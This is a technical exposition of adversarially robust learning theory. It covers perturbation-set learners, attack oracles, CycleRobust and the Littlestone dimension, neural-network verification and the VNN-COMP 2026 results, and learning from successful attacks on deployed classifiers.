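Suppose the real dataset is (0.1, +) and (1.1, +). After training on the second example, the learner outputs − at 0.2 and fails on the first. After training on the first, it outputs + at 1.2 and succeeds on the second. Each of the four datasets has one such failure, corresponding to its one outgoing edge. There are as many edges as datasets, so no orientation gives every dataset fewer than one failure.

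Several datasets may be consistent with the sample and z, so the learner considers every example that the adversary could have turned into z and that forms a vertex with the sample. If all these examples have the same label, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it looks for a dataset that receives all of its edges for z, and outputs the label of the example added to the sample to form that dataset. At most one label can have such a dataset. If neither label has one, the learner outputs +.

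The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples with at least one outgoing edge. Several outgoing edges at the same example count once, because the adversary needs only one successful alteration. If the largest adversarial out-degree is q, then by the leave-one-out argument the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most q/n. The best learner of this kind uses an orientation that minimizes q.

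### Why the best orientation gives a nearly optimal learner

Any other learner A also determines an orientation. To construct it, we train A on n random draws, with replacement, from a dataset of 2n examples. For each example, we compute the probability that A fails on it, given that the example was not drawn. If this probability is below 1/2, we direct the example's edges towards the dataset.

This rule never directs an edge both ways. The datasets at the edge's two ends differ in only one example, so when that example is not drawn, A's training data has the same distribution in both cases. The two cases have opposite correct labels at z, so A cannot be right more than half the time in both.

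An outgoing edge therefore requires a failure probability of at least 1/2, and each example is left out of the sample with probability at least 1/2, so the adversarial out-degree is at most 8n times A's worst-case expected robust risk. The same bound holds for the best orientation. Dividing it by 2n, the number of examples, Montasser and colleagues conclude that their learner, given 2n − 1 examples, has at most four times the worst-case expected robust risk of any learner given n.

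### A dimension for each pair

The graph also gives a dimension for the pair (H, U), written g here. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has a dataset with adversarial out-degree at least n/3 under every orientation. The pair is robustly learnable if and only if g is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is at least of order g/ε and at most of order

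(g·log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic setting, the upper bound has ε² in place of the ε outside the logarithm.

With the all-powerful adversary, all examples in a dataset must share one label. For n ≥ 2, no single example can then change its label, so the graph has no edges and g = 1. With p protected features, some orientation keeps every adversarial out-degree to at most p, so g ≤ 3p. With n pairs of touching intervals, 2^n datasets form an n-dimensional cube with n·2^(n−1) edges, so under any orientation some dataset has at least n/2 outgoing edges. This holds for every n, so g is infinite.

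In 2022, the best general upper bound on g in terms of the class alone had order d·d*, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser reduced it to order d in 2026, confirming Conjecture 3 of the 2022 paper. An order-d bound also follows from the leave-one-out bound for binomial bagging. If each edge points towards the dataset whose label at z agrees with the vote trained on the n − 1 shared examples, then an example has an outgoing edge only if the vote fails on it. No adversarial out-degree therefore exceeds 60d, and g is at most 180d.

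The definition of g is hard to apply because it refers to every orientation of a graph that may be infinite. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that a simpler characterization "remains elusive". Conjecture 1 of the 2022 paper proposes one, in which the optimal number of examples, for fixed ε and δ, is proportional to the full-degree dimension. This dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph consists of datasets that each have an edge at all n of their examples. Its definition does not involve orientations, and it equals the VC dimension when U(x) = {x}.

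Robustly shattered points always produce a cube, in which the two options for each example occur in every combination. The full-degree dimension also counts looser structures called pseudo-cubes. For example, eight datasets of two examples can form a ring whose edges alternate between changing the first example and changing the second. Every dataset then has an edge for each example, but the ring contains no square, which is the cube for two examples.

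The same distinction matters in ordinary learning with more than two labels, where the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, which corresponds to pseudo-cubes, determines which classes are learnable. The Natarajan dimension, which corresponds to cubes, does not. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, Pabbaraju (2026) proved a 2014 conjecture that the DS dimension bounds the density of the corresponding graphs. This makes Conjecture 1 more plausible, but Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed it as open five months later.

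### Perturbation sets with at most k members

If every U(x) has at most k members, a finite d is enough even for RERM, but the number of examples can depend on k. In 2018, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved an agnostic bound with a main term of order d·k·log(k)/ε². In 2019, Montasser and colleagues reduced the factor k·log k to log k, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. For k = 1,000, the factor falls from about 6,900 to about 7.

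The improvement came from their compression learner. A sample of m examples has at most km altered inputs, so boosting needs O(log(km)) rounds to classify them all correctly, and the learner can reconstruct the resulting vote from O(d·log(km)) examples. They did not know whether a proper learner could match this bound, but the later analysis of RERM showed that one can.

Proper learners cannot remove the factor log k in general. In the hard block for m = 5, each perturbation set contains the original input and 1,001 private points, so k is 1,002. A proper learner with five examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on some distribution, even though d is 1. For any m, k is below 2^(3m) in these blocks, so a proper learner needs more than (log₂ k)/3 examples to guarantee an expected robust risk below 1/4 on every distribution.

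Improper learners do not need the factor that depends on k. The 2019 bound with d·d* was already independent of k, and Montasser's bound for bagging is both independent of k and linear in d.

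## Learning with a perfect attack oracle

The learners in the previous sections all use the perturbation map U. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues studied what a learner can do without a description of U. It still has clean labelled examples, and it can test classifiers against an attack procedure that has U built in.

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y). It either certifies that f outputs y on all of U(x) or returns some z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y. The oracle complexity of a learner is the number of calls to the oracle, or queries, that it needs.

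In the threshold example from the first section, the adversary can move 0.55 anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. If the learner submits the threshold at 0.5 with the example (0.55, +), the oracle returns some point from 0.45 up to 0.5, such as 0.47. This shows that 0.47 belongs to U(0.55), but not how much further the set extends. If the learner submits the threshold at 0.44, the oracle certifies that threshold.

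Real attacks on neural networks are much weaker than this oracle because they can miss successful alterations, so a failed attack does not prove that none exists. The oracle also accepts any function from inputs to labels, including artificial ones that nobody would deploy. It is deterministic and has no memory, so the same query always gets the same reply. Some of the proofs below depend on these last two properties.

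The advantage of the model is that the learning algorithm stays the same when U changes. To train against several kinds of alteration, one can build a separate oracle for each kind and submit the classifier to each in turn until one returns a mistake. Together, the oracles act as a perfect attack oracle for the union of the perturbation sets.

### Knowing U but having only an ordinary learner

Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that a learner that knows U and can run RERM needs no more examples than in ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. But most existing learning algorithms are built to reduce the 0-1 risk. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows how to use such an algorithm as a component of a robust learner.

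Suppose that every perturbation set has at most k members and that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. The reduction adds every alteration of the m training examples to the sample and boosts the ordinary learner on the result. After on the order of log(mk) rounds, a majority vote is right on all the altered inputs, which is what RERM would have achieved. A second layer of boosting, like the one in the 2019 compression learner, ensures a low robust risk on new examples. The total number of calls to the ordinary learner is of order

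(log m + log k)² + log(1/δ),

and the number of examples does not depend on k.

Some dependence on k is unavoidable. For some perturbation maps, any such reduction must call some ordinary learner at least log k/log(2/ε) times, even when that learner's classifiers have VC dimension 1. With a million alterations per input and ε = 0.05, this is at least four calls. Listing all the alterations is a greater practical difficulty, because it takes time and memory proportional to k. Montasser and colleagues point out that a procedure for sampling alterations with prescribed weights would make the list unnecessary.

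An ordinary learner is much less useful if U is available only through the attack oracle. The same paper proves that a reduction may then need k queries, even with ERM for a class of VC dimension 1. For example, suppose each classifier in H outputs − at exactly one point, and a training example labelled + has a hidden perturbation set of k points. ERM may return a classifier that outputs − at a point in this set. The oracle returns that point, and the learner adds it to the data with label +. ERM may then return a classifier that outputs − at another point in the set, and this can happen k times.

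A learner that predicts + everywhere until it sees an example labeled − would get its certificate on the first query. Unlike ERM, it makes at most one mistake on any sequence of examples that some classifier in H labels correctly.

### Online learning and the Littlestone dimension

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, in any order, and need not be drawn from a distribution. In each round, the learner applies its current classifier to the next input and then sees the correct label. The only assumption is that some classifier in H labels the whole sequence correctly. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any such sequence.

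Nick Littlestone showed in 1987 that a tree determines the best possible mistake bound. Each node of a Littlestone tree holds an input and has two branches, one for + and one for −. For every path down the tree, some classifier in H must label each input on the path with the sign of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

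An example is the class of 16 thresholds t = 1 to 16 on the inputs 1 to 16, where threshold t labels inputs from t upward + and the rest −. If the root of the tree is 8, the label + leaves thresholds 1 to 8 and the label − leaves 9 to 16. The next level has 4 and 12, and after four levels each path leads to a single threshold. L is therefore 4, although the VC dimension d is 1. With thresholds on the interval [0, 1], the halving can continue forever, so L is infinite, but d is still 1.

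L is never less than d, because a shattered set gives a tree with the same input at every node of a level. For a finite class, L is at most log₂|H|, because each of the tree's 2^L paths needs a different classifier. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters therefore has an L of at most 160 million.

An opponent can force L mistakes by going down the tree and always declaring the learner's prediction wrong. The standard optimal algorithm never makes more than L. It keeps the set V of all classifiers in H that agree with the examples so far. For a new input x, it splits V into the classifiers that output + and those that output −, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same Littlestone dimension as V, because placing x above their two trees would then give a deeper tree for V. Each mistake therefore reduces the dimension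 of V by at least 1.

### CycleRobust

Montasser and colleagues' CycleRobust algorithm turns any online learner into a robust learner. It goes through the training examples in order and submits each one to the oracle with the online learner's current classifier. If the oracle returns an alteration z of an example with label y, the online learner updates its classifier using (z, y). CycleRobust then moves on to the next example. It stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no alterations.

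For example, take the 16 thresholds and the training examples (2, −) and (15, +). Their hidden perturbation sets are {2, …, 5} and {7, …, 15}. The online learner uses halving, which outputs the majority vote of all thresholds that agree with the data so far. Ties go to −. In this example, the vote is always a threshold, and it starts at 9.

| Query | Threshold submitted | Example | Reply | Thresholds left |
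| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | (2, −) | certified | 1 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 | (15, +) | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 3 | 5 | (2, −) | 5 | 6 to 8 |
| 4 | 7 | (15, +) | certified | 6 to 8 |
| 5 | 7 | (2, −) | certified | 6 to 8 |
| 6 | 7 | (15, +) | certified | 6 to 8 |

CycleRobust returns threshold 7 after two mistakes and six queries. It could have stopped after the fifth query, because by then threshold 7 had a certificate for both examples. The oracle revealed only one new member of each perturbation set, and the algorithm did not have to determine the rest.

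In general, every failure is a mistake by the online learner on an example (z, y) that the robust classifier in H labels correctly, so there are at most L failures. At most L passes therefore contain a failure, and one more pass without a failure completes the run. CycleRobust thus makes at most m(L + 1) queries, which is 10 for the 16 thresholds and two examples.

### Why the classifier also works on new examples

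A classifier that is robust on the training sample may still fail on new examples, as RERM's does on the hard blocks. CycleRobust avoids this because its classifier depends on at most L training examples.

The argument requires a conservative online learner, which changes its classifier only after a mistake. If the oracle never returned a mistake on a training example, that example never changed the classifier. Because the oracle is also deterministic and has no memory, the run on the remaining examples is the same without that example. We can therefore delete any number of such examples without changing the result.

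Now split the m training examples into 2L blocks of equal size. The examples that caused failures lie in at most L of these blocks, so CycleRobust would have returned the same classifier if it had run on only L blocks. The other m/2 examples then serve as a fresh test. A classifier with robust risk above ε passes this test with probability at most e^(−εm/2), and there are fewer than 4^L ways to choose L of the blocks. The probability that CycleRobust returns a classifier with robust risk above ε is therefore at most

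4^L · e^(−εm/2).

The number of examples needed is therefore of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε. The compression argument for the 2019 learner had to allow for m^k choices of k examples, which added a factor of log m. That factor is absent here because the number of choices does not depend on m.

For the 16 thresholds, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives 408 examples and at most 2,040 queries.

In their 2020 paper, Montasser and colleagues used each example only once, which takes fewer queries but more examples. The learner can stop when the oracle has found no successful attack on one classifier for ln((L + 1)/δ)/ε examples in a row, because a classifier with robust risk above ε is unlikely to have such a long run. For the 16 thresholds, a run of 125 examples is enough. The learner tries at most five classifiers, so it needs at most 625 examples and 625 queries.

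### Fewer examples, more queries

The sample sizes of both learners grow with L, which can be far larger than d. For a class of about a million thresholds, L is 20 while d is 1. The 2021 paper also gives a learner, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), whose sample size depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d*. RLUA adapts the 2019 compression learner, which uses U in two places.

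First, RLUA runs CycleRobust on small subsets of the sample instead of RERM, which the 2019 learner uses. Like RERM, CycleRobust returns a classifier with no robust errors on the examples it receives.

Second, the 2019 learner groups alterations that the same classifiers get wrong and keeps one from each group. RLUA cannot list the alterations, but it can use the oracle to find one from every group. For an example (x, y), it keeps a list of inputs that starts with x alone. It builds an artificial classifier that outputs y for any input in the same group as one on the list, and the opposite label for all other inputs. If the oracle returns a mistake, that input must be in U(x) and belong to a new group, so RLUA adds it to the list and repeats the process. When the oracle certifies that there are no mistakes, the list covers every group.

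In the example with 16 thresholds, running CycleRobust on (2, −) alone gives threshold 9, and running it on (15, +) alone gives threshold 5. Both thresholds label 15 correctly, so the first artificial classifier for (15, +) outputs + wherever both thresholds do, from 9 upward. The oracle returns 8, which threshold 5 labels correctly but threshold 9 does not. The next artificial classifier outputs + from 5 upward, and the oracle certifies it. The two inputs 15 and 8 therefore represent all nine members of the hidden set. The same steps for (2, −) give the inputs 2 and 5.

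These artificial classifiers are thresholds here, but in general they lie outside H, so RLUA needs an oracle that accepts any classifier. CycleRobust submits only classifiers that its online learner produces.

RLUA then boosts on the listed inputs and thins out the vote, as in 2019. It needs on the order of d·d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of queries is of order

2^(O(d²·d*²·log² d*)) · L,

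again ignoring some smaller terms. If d is 2 and d* is 7, then d²·d*² is 196, and 2^196 is about 10^59. Most of these queries come from running CycleRobust on every subset of a given size.

Montasser pointed out in 2026 that bagging reduces this exponential factor to a polynomial in d and d*. The learner runs CycleRobust on random resamples and takes a majority vote, so it no longer needs every subset or the lists of alterations.

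An online learner's classifiers may lie outside H, which complicates the analysis. Hanneke, Livni and Moran showed in 2021 that majority votes, each combining on the order of d* members of H, are enough for a mistake bound of order L. The VC dimension of these votes is of order d·d*·log d*, and their dual VC dimension is of order d*·log d*. Substituting these into the bagging theorem gives the last row of the table below, which omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

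| Learner | Examples | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass (2020) | L/ε | L/ε |
| CycleRobust (2021) | L/ε | L²/ε |
| RLUA (2021) | d·d*²/ε | exponential in d and d*, times L |
| Bagging with CycleRobust (2026) | d·d*/ε | d·d*²·L/ε |

With bagging, the sample size is still about d* times larger than when U is known. This factor disappears if the online learner's classifiers all belong to H, as they do when the halving algorithm learns thresholds.

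### When no classifier in H is perfect

In the agnostic setting, an online learner may keep making mistakes indefinitely, so CycleRobust may never stop. Montasser and colleagues adapted the weighted majority algorithm for this case.

Suppose first that H is finite. The learner starts by giving each classifier in H a weight of 1. For each training example in turn, it submits the weighted majority vote to the oracle. If the oracle returns a mistake z, the learner halves the weight of every classifier that is wrong at z. These classifiers held at least half of the total weight, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value.

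Let B be the number of training examples on which the best classifier in H fails. That classifier loses half its weight at most B times, so its final weight is at least 2^(−B). After M failures of the vote, the total weight is at most (3/4)^M·|H|. Comparing the two gives

M ≤ 2.41·(B + log₂|H|).

For the 16 thresholds, M is at most 2.41·B + 9.6. If the learner reduces the weights by less than half each time, the factor on B gets closer to 2 but stays above it, because the vote can fail when thresholds with only half the weight are wrong.

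For an infinite class with finite L, the learner takes a vote among "experts" instead of members of H. Each expert follows the standard optimal algorithm, except that it predicts the opposite label in up to L rounds fixed in advance. One of these experts agrees with the best classifier in H at every point the oracle returns. With L = 4 and 1,000 rounds there are about 42 billion experts, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

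Finally, the learner picks one of the votes from its run at random. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, this gives a robust risk of at most 2R* + ε. It takes on the order of (L·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples and m² queries. If R* is 0.2, the guarantee is only 0.4 + ε.

A second learner reaches a robust risk of R* + ε with on the order of d·d*²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. It uses the same reduction to the realizable setting as Montasser's agnostic learner, but it has no RERM, so it finds the largest subset free of robust errors by running CycleRobust on every subset. That takes 2^m runs for m examples, or about 10^30 for 100 examples, and replacing RLUA with bagging does not reduce the number of runs.

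### Linear classifiers and the ellipsoid method

Halving and the standard optimal algorithm have to keep track of every classifier that is still possible, which is usually infeasible. For linear classifiers there is an efficient alternative, which Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, base on the ellipsoid method from convex optimisation. ("Halfspace" is another name for a linear classifier.)

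A weight vector w classifies the training sample robustly if y·(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x). There may be infinitely many of these conditions, but each one restricts w to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so the solutions form a convex set.

The ellipsoid method encloses the solutions in an ellipsoid and submits its centre w to the oracle with each training example. If the oracle returns z for an example with label y, then every solution w′ satisfies y·(w′·z) > 0, while w does not. For instance, if w = (1, 0) and the oracle returns z = (−0.1, 1) for an example with label +, then every solution has w₂ > 0.1·w₁. The method discards the part of the ellipsoid that violates this inequality and encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume.

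With n features, the ellipsoid method takes on the order of n²b steps to find a solution, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions, the examples and the perturbations. Each step takes at most m queries. The method is in effect an online learner with a mistake bound of order n²b.

For linear classifiers, one can sometimes build the perfect attack oracle too. This requires a separation procedure for U(x), which takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a flat boundary that separates z from U(x). To attack w on (x, y), one runs the ellipsoid method again, this time over inputs, and either finds a point z in U(x) where y·(w·z) ≤ 0 or shows that none exists.

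This search requires a convex set. If U(x) is not convex, one can use its convex hull instead, because a linear classifier that is right on all of U(x) is also right on every weighted average of points in U(x). The method therefore covers norm balls and sets such as the rotated copies of an image, provided there is an efficient separation procedure for the hull.

An approximate version of the separation procedure is also necessary for efficiently computing the robust loss of linear classifiers. Montasser and colleagues proved this by showing how to use such a computation to separate points from U(x) efficiently, up to any chosen error. To test a point z, they search for a linear classifier that outputs + on all of U(x) and − at z. One exists if z lies outside the convex set U(x), and its weights define the separating boundary.

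A single wrong label can make the ellipsoid method discard the true solution. For norm balls of radius γ, the same paper gives a learner that tolerates labels that each flip with a probability η below 1/2. It minimises a convex surrogate loss that falls steeply up to a margin of γ and gently beyond it. If the true classifier is robust at radius γ on the unflipped labels, the learner efficiently finds a classifier whose robust risk is at most η + ε at a slightly smaller radius. Convex losses can work here because no input is equally likely to get either label.

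### Why the Littlestone dimension must be finite

For CycleRobust, both the sample size and the number of queries can grow without limit as L grows. RLUA and bagging remove the dependence on L from the sample size but not from the number of queries. Montasser and colleagues proved that the number of queries must depend on L to some extent, even for a learner that knows the data distribution exactly.

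With the same 16 thresholds, suppose the distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of (1, −) and (16, +). The adversary has a secret threshold t between 2 and 16. It can turn 1 into any input below t, and 16 into any input from t upward. Threshold t has zero robust risk. Any classifier that labels one of the 16 inputs differently fails on at least one of the two examples, so its robust risk is at least 1/2. To succeed, the learner has to identify t among 15 possibilities.

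Examples do not help because the learner already knows both. Its only source of information is the oracle, and the rules allow the oracle to be unhelpful. When a classifier makes several mistakes, this oracle returns the one closest to the original input. If the learner submits f with the example (1, −), the only mistake the oracle can return is the lowest input that f labels +. The oracle returns that input if the input is below t, and issues a certificate otherwise. Each reply therefore reveals only whether t is above a certain value. The same is true for (16, +), and swapping the labels in the queries does not help.

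Three queries can produce at most eight different sequences of replies, so the learner can return at most eight different classifiers, which is too few for 15 possible thresholds. Four queries are enough if the learner uses binary search.

By the same count, a learner needs at least log₂(N − 1) queries for N thresholds. The published theorem gives a bound half as large. If the adversary picks t at random, any learner with q queries, even one that chooses them at random, identifies t with probability at most 2^q/(N − 1), which is about 0.1% for ten queries and a million thresholds.

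The bound depends on which mistakes the oracle returns. If it always returned the mistake furthest from the original input, one query would be enough. The learner could submit the classifier that always outputs +, with (1, −), and the oracle would return t − 1. An attack that returns extreme alterations can be far more informative than the definition requires.

The argument applies to any class that contains N thresholds, meaning that there are inputs x_1, …, x_N and classifiers h_1, …, h_N in H such that h_i outputs + at x_j exactly when j ≥ i. The threshold dimension T is the largest such N. Results by Saharon Shelah and Wilfrid Hodges in mathematical logic relate it to the Littlestone dimension:

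⌊log₂ L⌋ ≤ T ≤ 2^L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If L is infinite, then T is infinite too. The class then contains arbitrarily many thresholds, and no finite number of queries is enough for every U. CycleRobust succeeds whenever L is finite. A class is therefore robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle, for every unknown U, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

Thresholds on [0, 1] are not learnable by this criterion, although they are among the easiest classes to learn when U is known. Linear classifiers with real-valued weights and inputs are not learnable either, since they contain arbitrarily many thresholds. The ellipsoid method avoids this problem by limiting the precision to b bits. Its number of queries must grow with b, because 2^b thresholds require about b queries.

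In the proof, the adversary can use any perturbation sets, including ones tailored to a secret threshold. A designer who can rule out most perturbation maps in advance may need far fewer queries.

### How many queries a particular class needs

For thresholds, the bounds nearly match. A class of N thresholds has Littlestone dimension L = ⌊log₂ N⌋, so the learner needs on the order of L queries. The one-pass learner uses on the order of L·log L queries for fixed ε and δ.

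For an arbitrary class, the lower bound on the number of queries is only of order log log L, because it grows with the logarithm of T, and T may be as small as log₂ L. If L is a million, the published bound guarantees only that the learner needs at least three queries, while the upper bounds are in the millions.

A similar count gives a better lower bound for classes with a large VC dimension. Suppose H shatters d points. The adversary secretly splits them into two groups, and can turn one input with label + into any point of the first group and one input with label − into any point of the second. The learner has to identify the split, and there are 2^d − 2 splits with no empty group. Each reply is one of the d points or a certificate, so the learner needs at least about d/log₂(d + 1) queries. For the class of all labellings of 1,000 points, where L is also 1,000, this is about 100 queries,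 while the published threshold bound gives five. The known bounds are therefore furthest apart for classes where L is much larger than both d and log T.

Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class needs on the order of L queries or whether some other dimension determines the number. They also asked for a learner whose sample size does not depend on L and whose number of queries is L times a polynomial in d and d*. Bagging now provides one. The more ambitious goal is a learner that needs only L times a polynomial in d alone. Bagging does not achieve this in general, since d* can be exponential in d. Montasser's lower bound on RERM calls does not rule out such a learner, because it does not cover learners that know H.

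## When the attacker is imperfect

The perfect attack oracle finds alterations that fool the classifier and certifies the classifier when none exist. Real procedures usually do only one of these, or do both slowly.

### Attacks and verifiers

The standard attack on neural networks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in U(x), computes how the loss changes with each input value, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves U(x), PGD moves back to the nearest point in the set. After a fixed number of steps, it restarts from another random point. PGD can miss inputs that fool the classifier, so a failed search does not prove that U(x) contains none.

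Incomplete verifiers can certify but sometimes reach no decision. They compute a lower bound on the score of the correct label that holds throughout U(x), and issue a certificate if the bound is positive. Suppose the input 0.5 has label +, the adversary can move it by up to 0.1, and the network's score is

f(z) = 0.15 − ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z),

where ReLU(a) is the larger of a and 0. This score equals 0.15 − |z − 0.5|, which is at least 0.05 within the adversary's reach, so the network is robust here. The simplest verifiers bound each ReLU separately. Each can be as large as 0.1, so they conclude only that the score is at least −0.05. They miss the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both be 0.1 at the same input.

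A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time. Most use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into parts and bounds each part. Splitting the example at 0.5 leaves one ReLU at zero in each half, so the lower bound is 0.05 in both and the verifier issues a certificate. Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. If the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it, the two lines here add up to exactly 0.1, which gives the bound of 0.05 without splitting.

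A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within U(x). With s undecided ReLUs, branch and bound can need 2^s subproblems (*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, 2026), or about a billion for s = 30.

### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a robustness question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

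Let the network have one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its score is the sum of two kinds of terms:

- for each clause, a ReLU such as ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if true-or-false inputs violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it, and
- for each variable, ReLU(x_i) − 2·ReLU(x_i − 0.5), which is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1.

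No term is ever negative, so the score is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Suppose the adversary starts from an example with label + whose inputs are all 0.5, and can change each input by up to 0.5. The classifier outputs + when the score is positive, so the adversary succeeds exactly when the formula has a solution. A perfect attack oracle for these networks would therefore solve 3-SAT, and if it always ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

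Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino built in much this way, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* makes the stronger claim that every complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved this.

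### The networks that verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool in two months, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
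| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

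The previous year's networks also ranged from a few hundred to 138 million parameters, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the adversary change only a single pixel, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers have only two or three layers, but attention uses operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The organisers of the three middle sets also removed problems that a basic bounding method could solve, so the success rates on those sets understate what verifiers can do on ordinary images.

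Verification can take too long even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no decision on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The network that was hardest to verify classified 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 60.3% of the images and left 14.3% undecided, so the network's robust accuracy on these images is between 60.3% and 74.6%. At 8/255, for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%, the verifier certified 35.5% of images and left only 1.3% undecided.

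Verifiers can also handle adversaries who change a few pixels by any amount. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so checking each set separately is slow. *FocusBranch* (2026) verified 2,799 of 3,189 problems in which the adversary could change three to six pixels, mostly within 30 minutes each. It verified 99.8% of the three-pixel problems.

### Error against a particular attacker

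If no verifier can handle a network, a learner may have only an attack such as PGD. Montasser and colleagues studied this situation in 2021. Let A be an attack procedure that takes a classifier h and a labelled example (x, y) and returns an altered input. The error of h against A is

err_A(h) = Pr[h(A(h, (x, y))) ≠ y],

where the probability covers both the draw of the example and any random choices A makes. If A always stays within U(x), this error is at most the robust risk. The two are equal if A never misses.

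The error against an attack A and the robust risk can also be as far apart as possible. Suppose the examples are 0.2 with label − and 0.8 with label +, each with probability 1/2, and the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.1. If A tries only the two ends of each interval of reachable inputs, it is a perfect attack on thresholds. Now suppose a classifier agrees with the threshold at 0.5 except in two narrow bands, outputting + from 0.15 to 0.1501 and − from 0.85 to 0.8501. A tries no point in either band, so the error against A is 0, while the robust risk is 1.

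If A instead makes 100 random guesses in each interval, it hits the band about 5% of the time. Gradients do not help if the score is flat outside the bands, because PGD then has no direction to follow. When the input has many dimensions, even a wide region is hard to hit at random. In a 784-pixel image, a region that covers half of each pixel's permitted range fills only 2^(−784) of the ℓ∞ ball.

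Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately trained networks to have this flaw. They chose an alteration of each selected example in advance and trained the network to mislabel the altered example, while also training it adversarially to resist every alteration that PGD found. They kept the margin of the planted error small, because attacks found confident errors more easily. They then discarded any example on which a stronger attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden errors in 26 networks. The robust loss on each of those examples is 1, but the attacks found no error.

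The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind. A simple tool that combined PGD with an incomplete verifier found none of the hidden errors, while α,β-CROWN found 45. So a classifier can do well against PGD and still fail on almost every example. However, these networks were built to make PGD fail, and ordinary training may produce such errors less often.

### Learning from successful attacks

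A learner can manage without certificates by continuing to learn after release. In the online model of Montasser and colleagues, each round starts with a fresh example (x, y) from D. The attacker knows the current classifier and replaces x with some z in U(x). The classifier labels z, and the learner sees the correct label y. If the attack succeeded, the learner updates its classifier. The goal is to limit the number of successful attacks.

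If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, each successful attack counts as a mistake by the online learner, as in CycleRobust, so the number of successful attacks is at most the learner's mistake bound. For the standard optimal algorithm, this bound is the Littlestone dimension L, so with 16 thresholds at most four attacks can ever succeed.

This guarantee still applies if the attacker starts out weak, improves, or switches to a new method, because a mistake bound holds for any sequence. The learner never needs to know whether a failed attack missed an adversarial example. But the successful attacks happen on a system in use, and the learner has to notice them and obtain the correct labels. The bound also does not limit when they happen, so an attacker who has found a weakness can save it for later.

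No learner can avoid some dependence on L. With N thresholds, the attacker can force at least ½·log₂(N − 1) successful attacks, even if the learner knows D. It does this with the construction from the previous section, in which a secret threshold determines the perturbation sets of two known examples. For 2^20 thresholds (about a million), the lower bound is 10 attacks and the upper bound is 20.

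The factor of ½ arises because the learner also gains information when this attacker fails. A learner using binary search roughly halves the set of possible thresholds in every round, but the attack succeeds in only about half of them. As with oracle queries, the lower bound for an arbitrary class is only of order log log L. Montasser and colleagues left open whether more clean examples could reduce the number of successful attacks for classes other than thresholds.

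### Releasing the longest survivor

Developers often have to finish training before they release a classifier. In that case, they can run the attacks themselves and release a classifier that has survived enough of them in a row. This is the longest-survivor technique, which Gallant introduced in 1986.

The algorithm is the one-pass learner from the previous section, with the attacker A in place of the perfect oracle. It returns the first classifier to survive

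ln((L + 1)/δ)/ε

attacks in a row.

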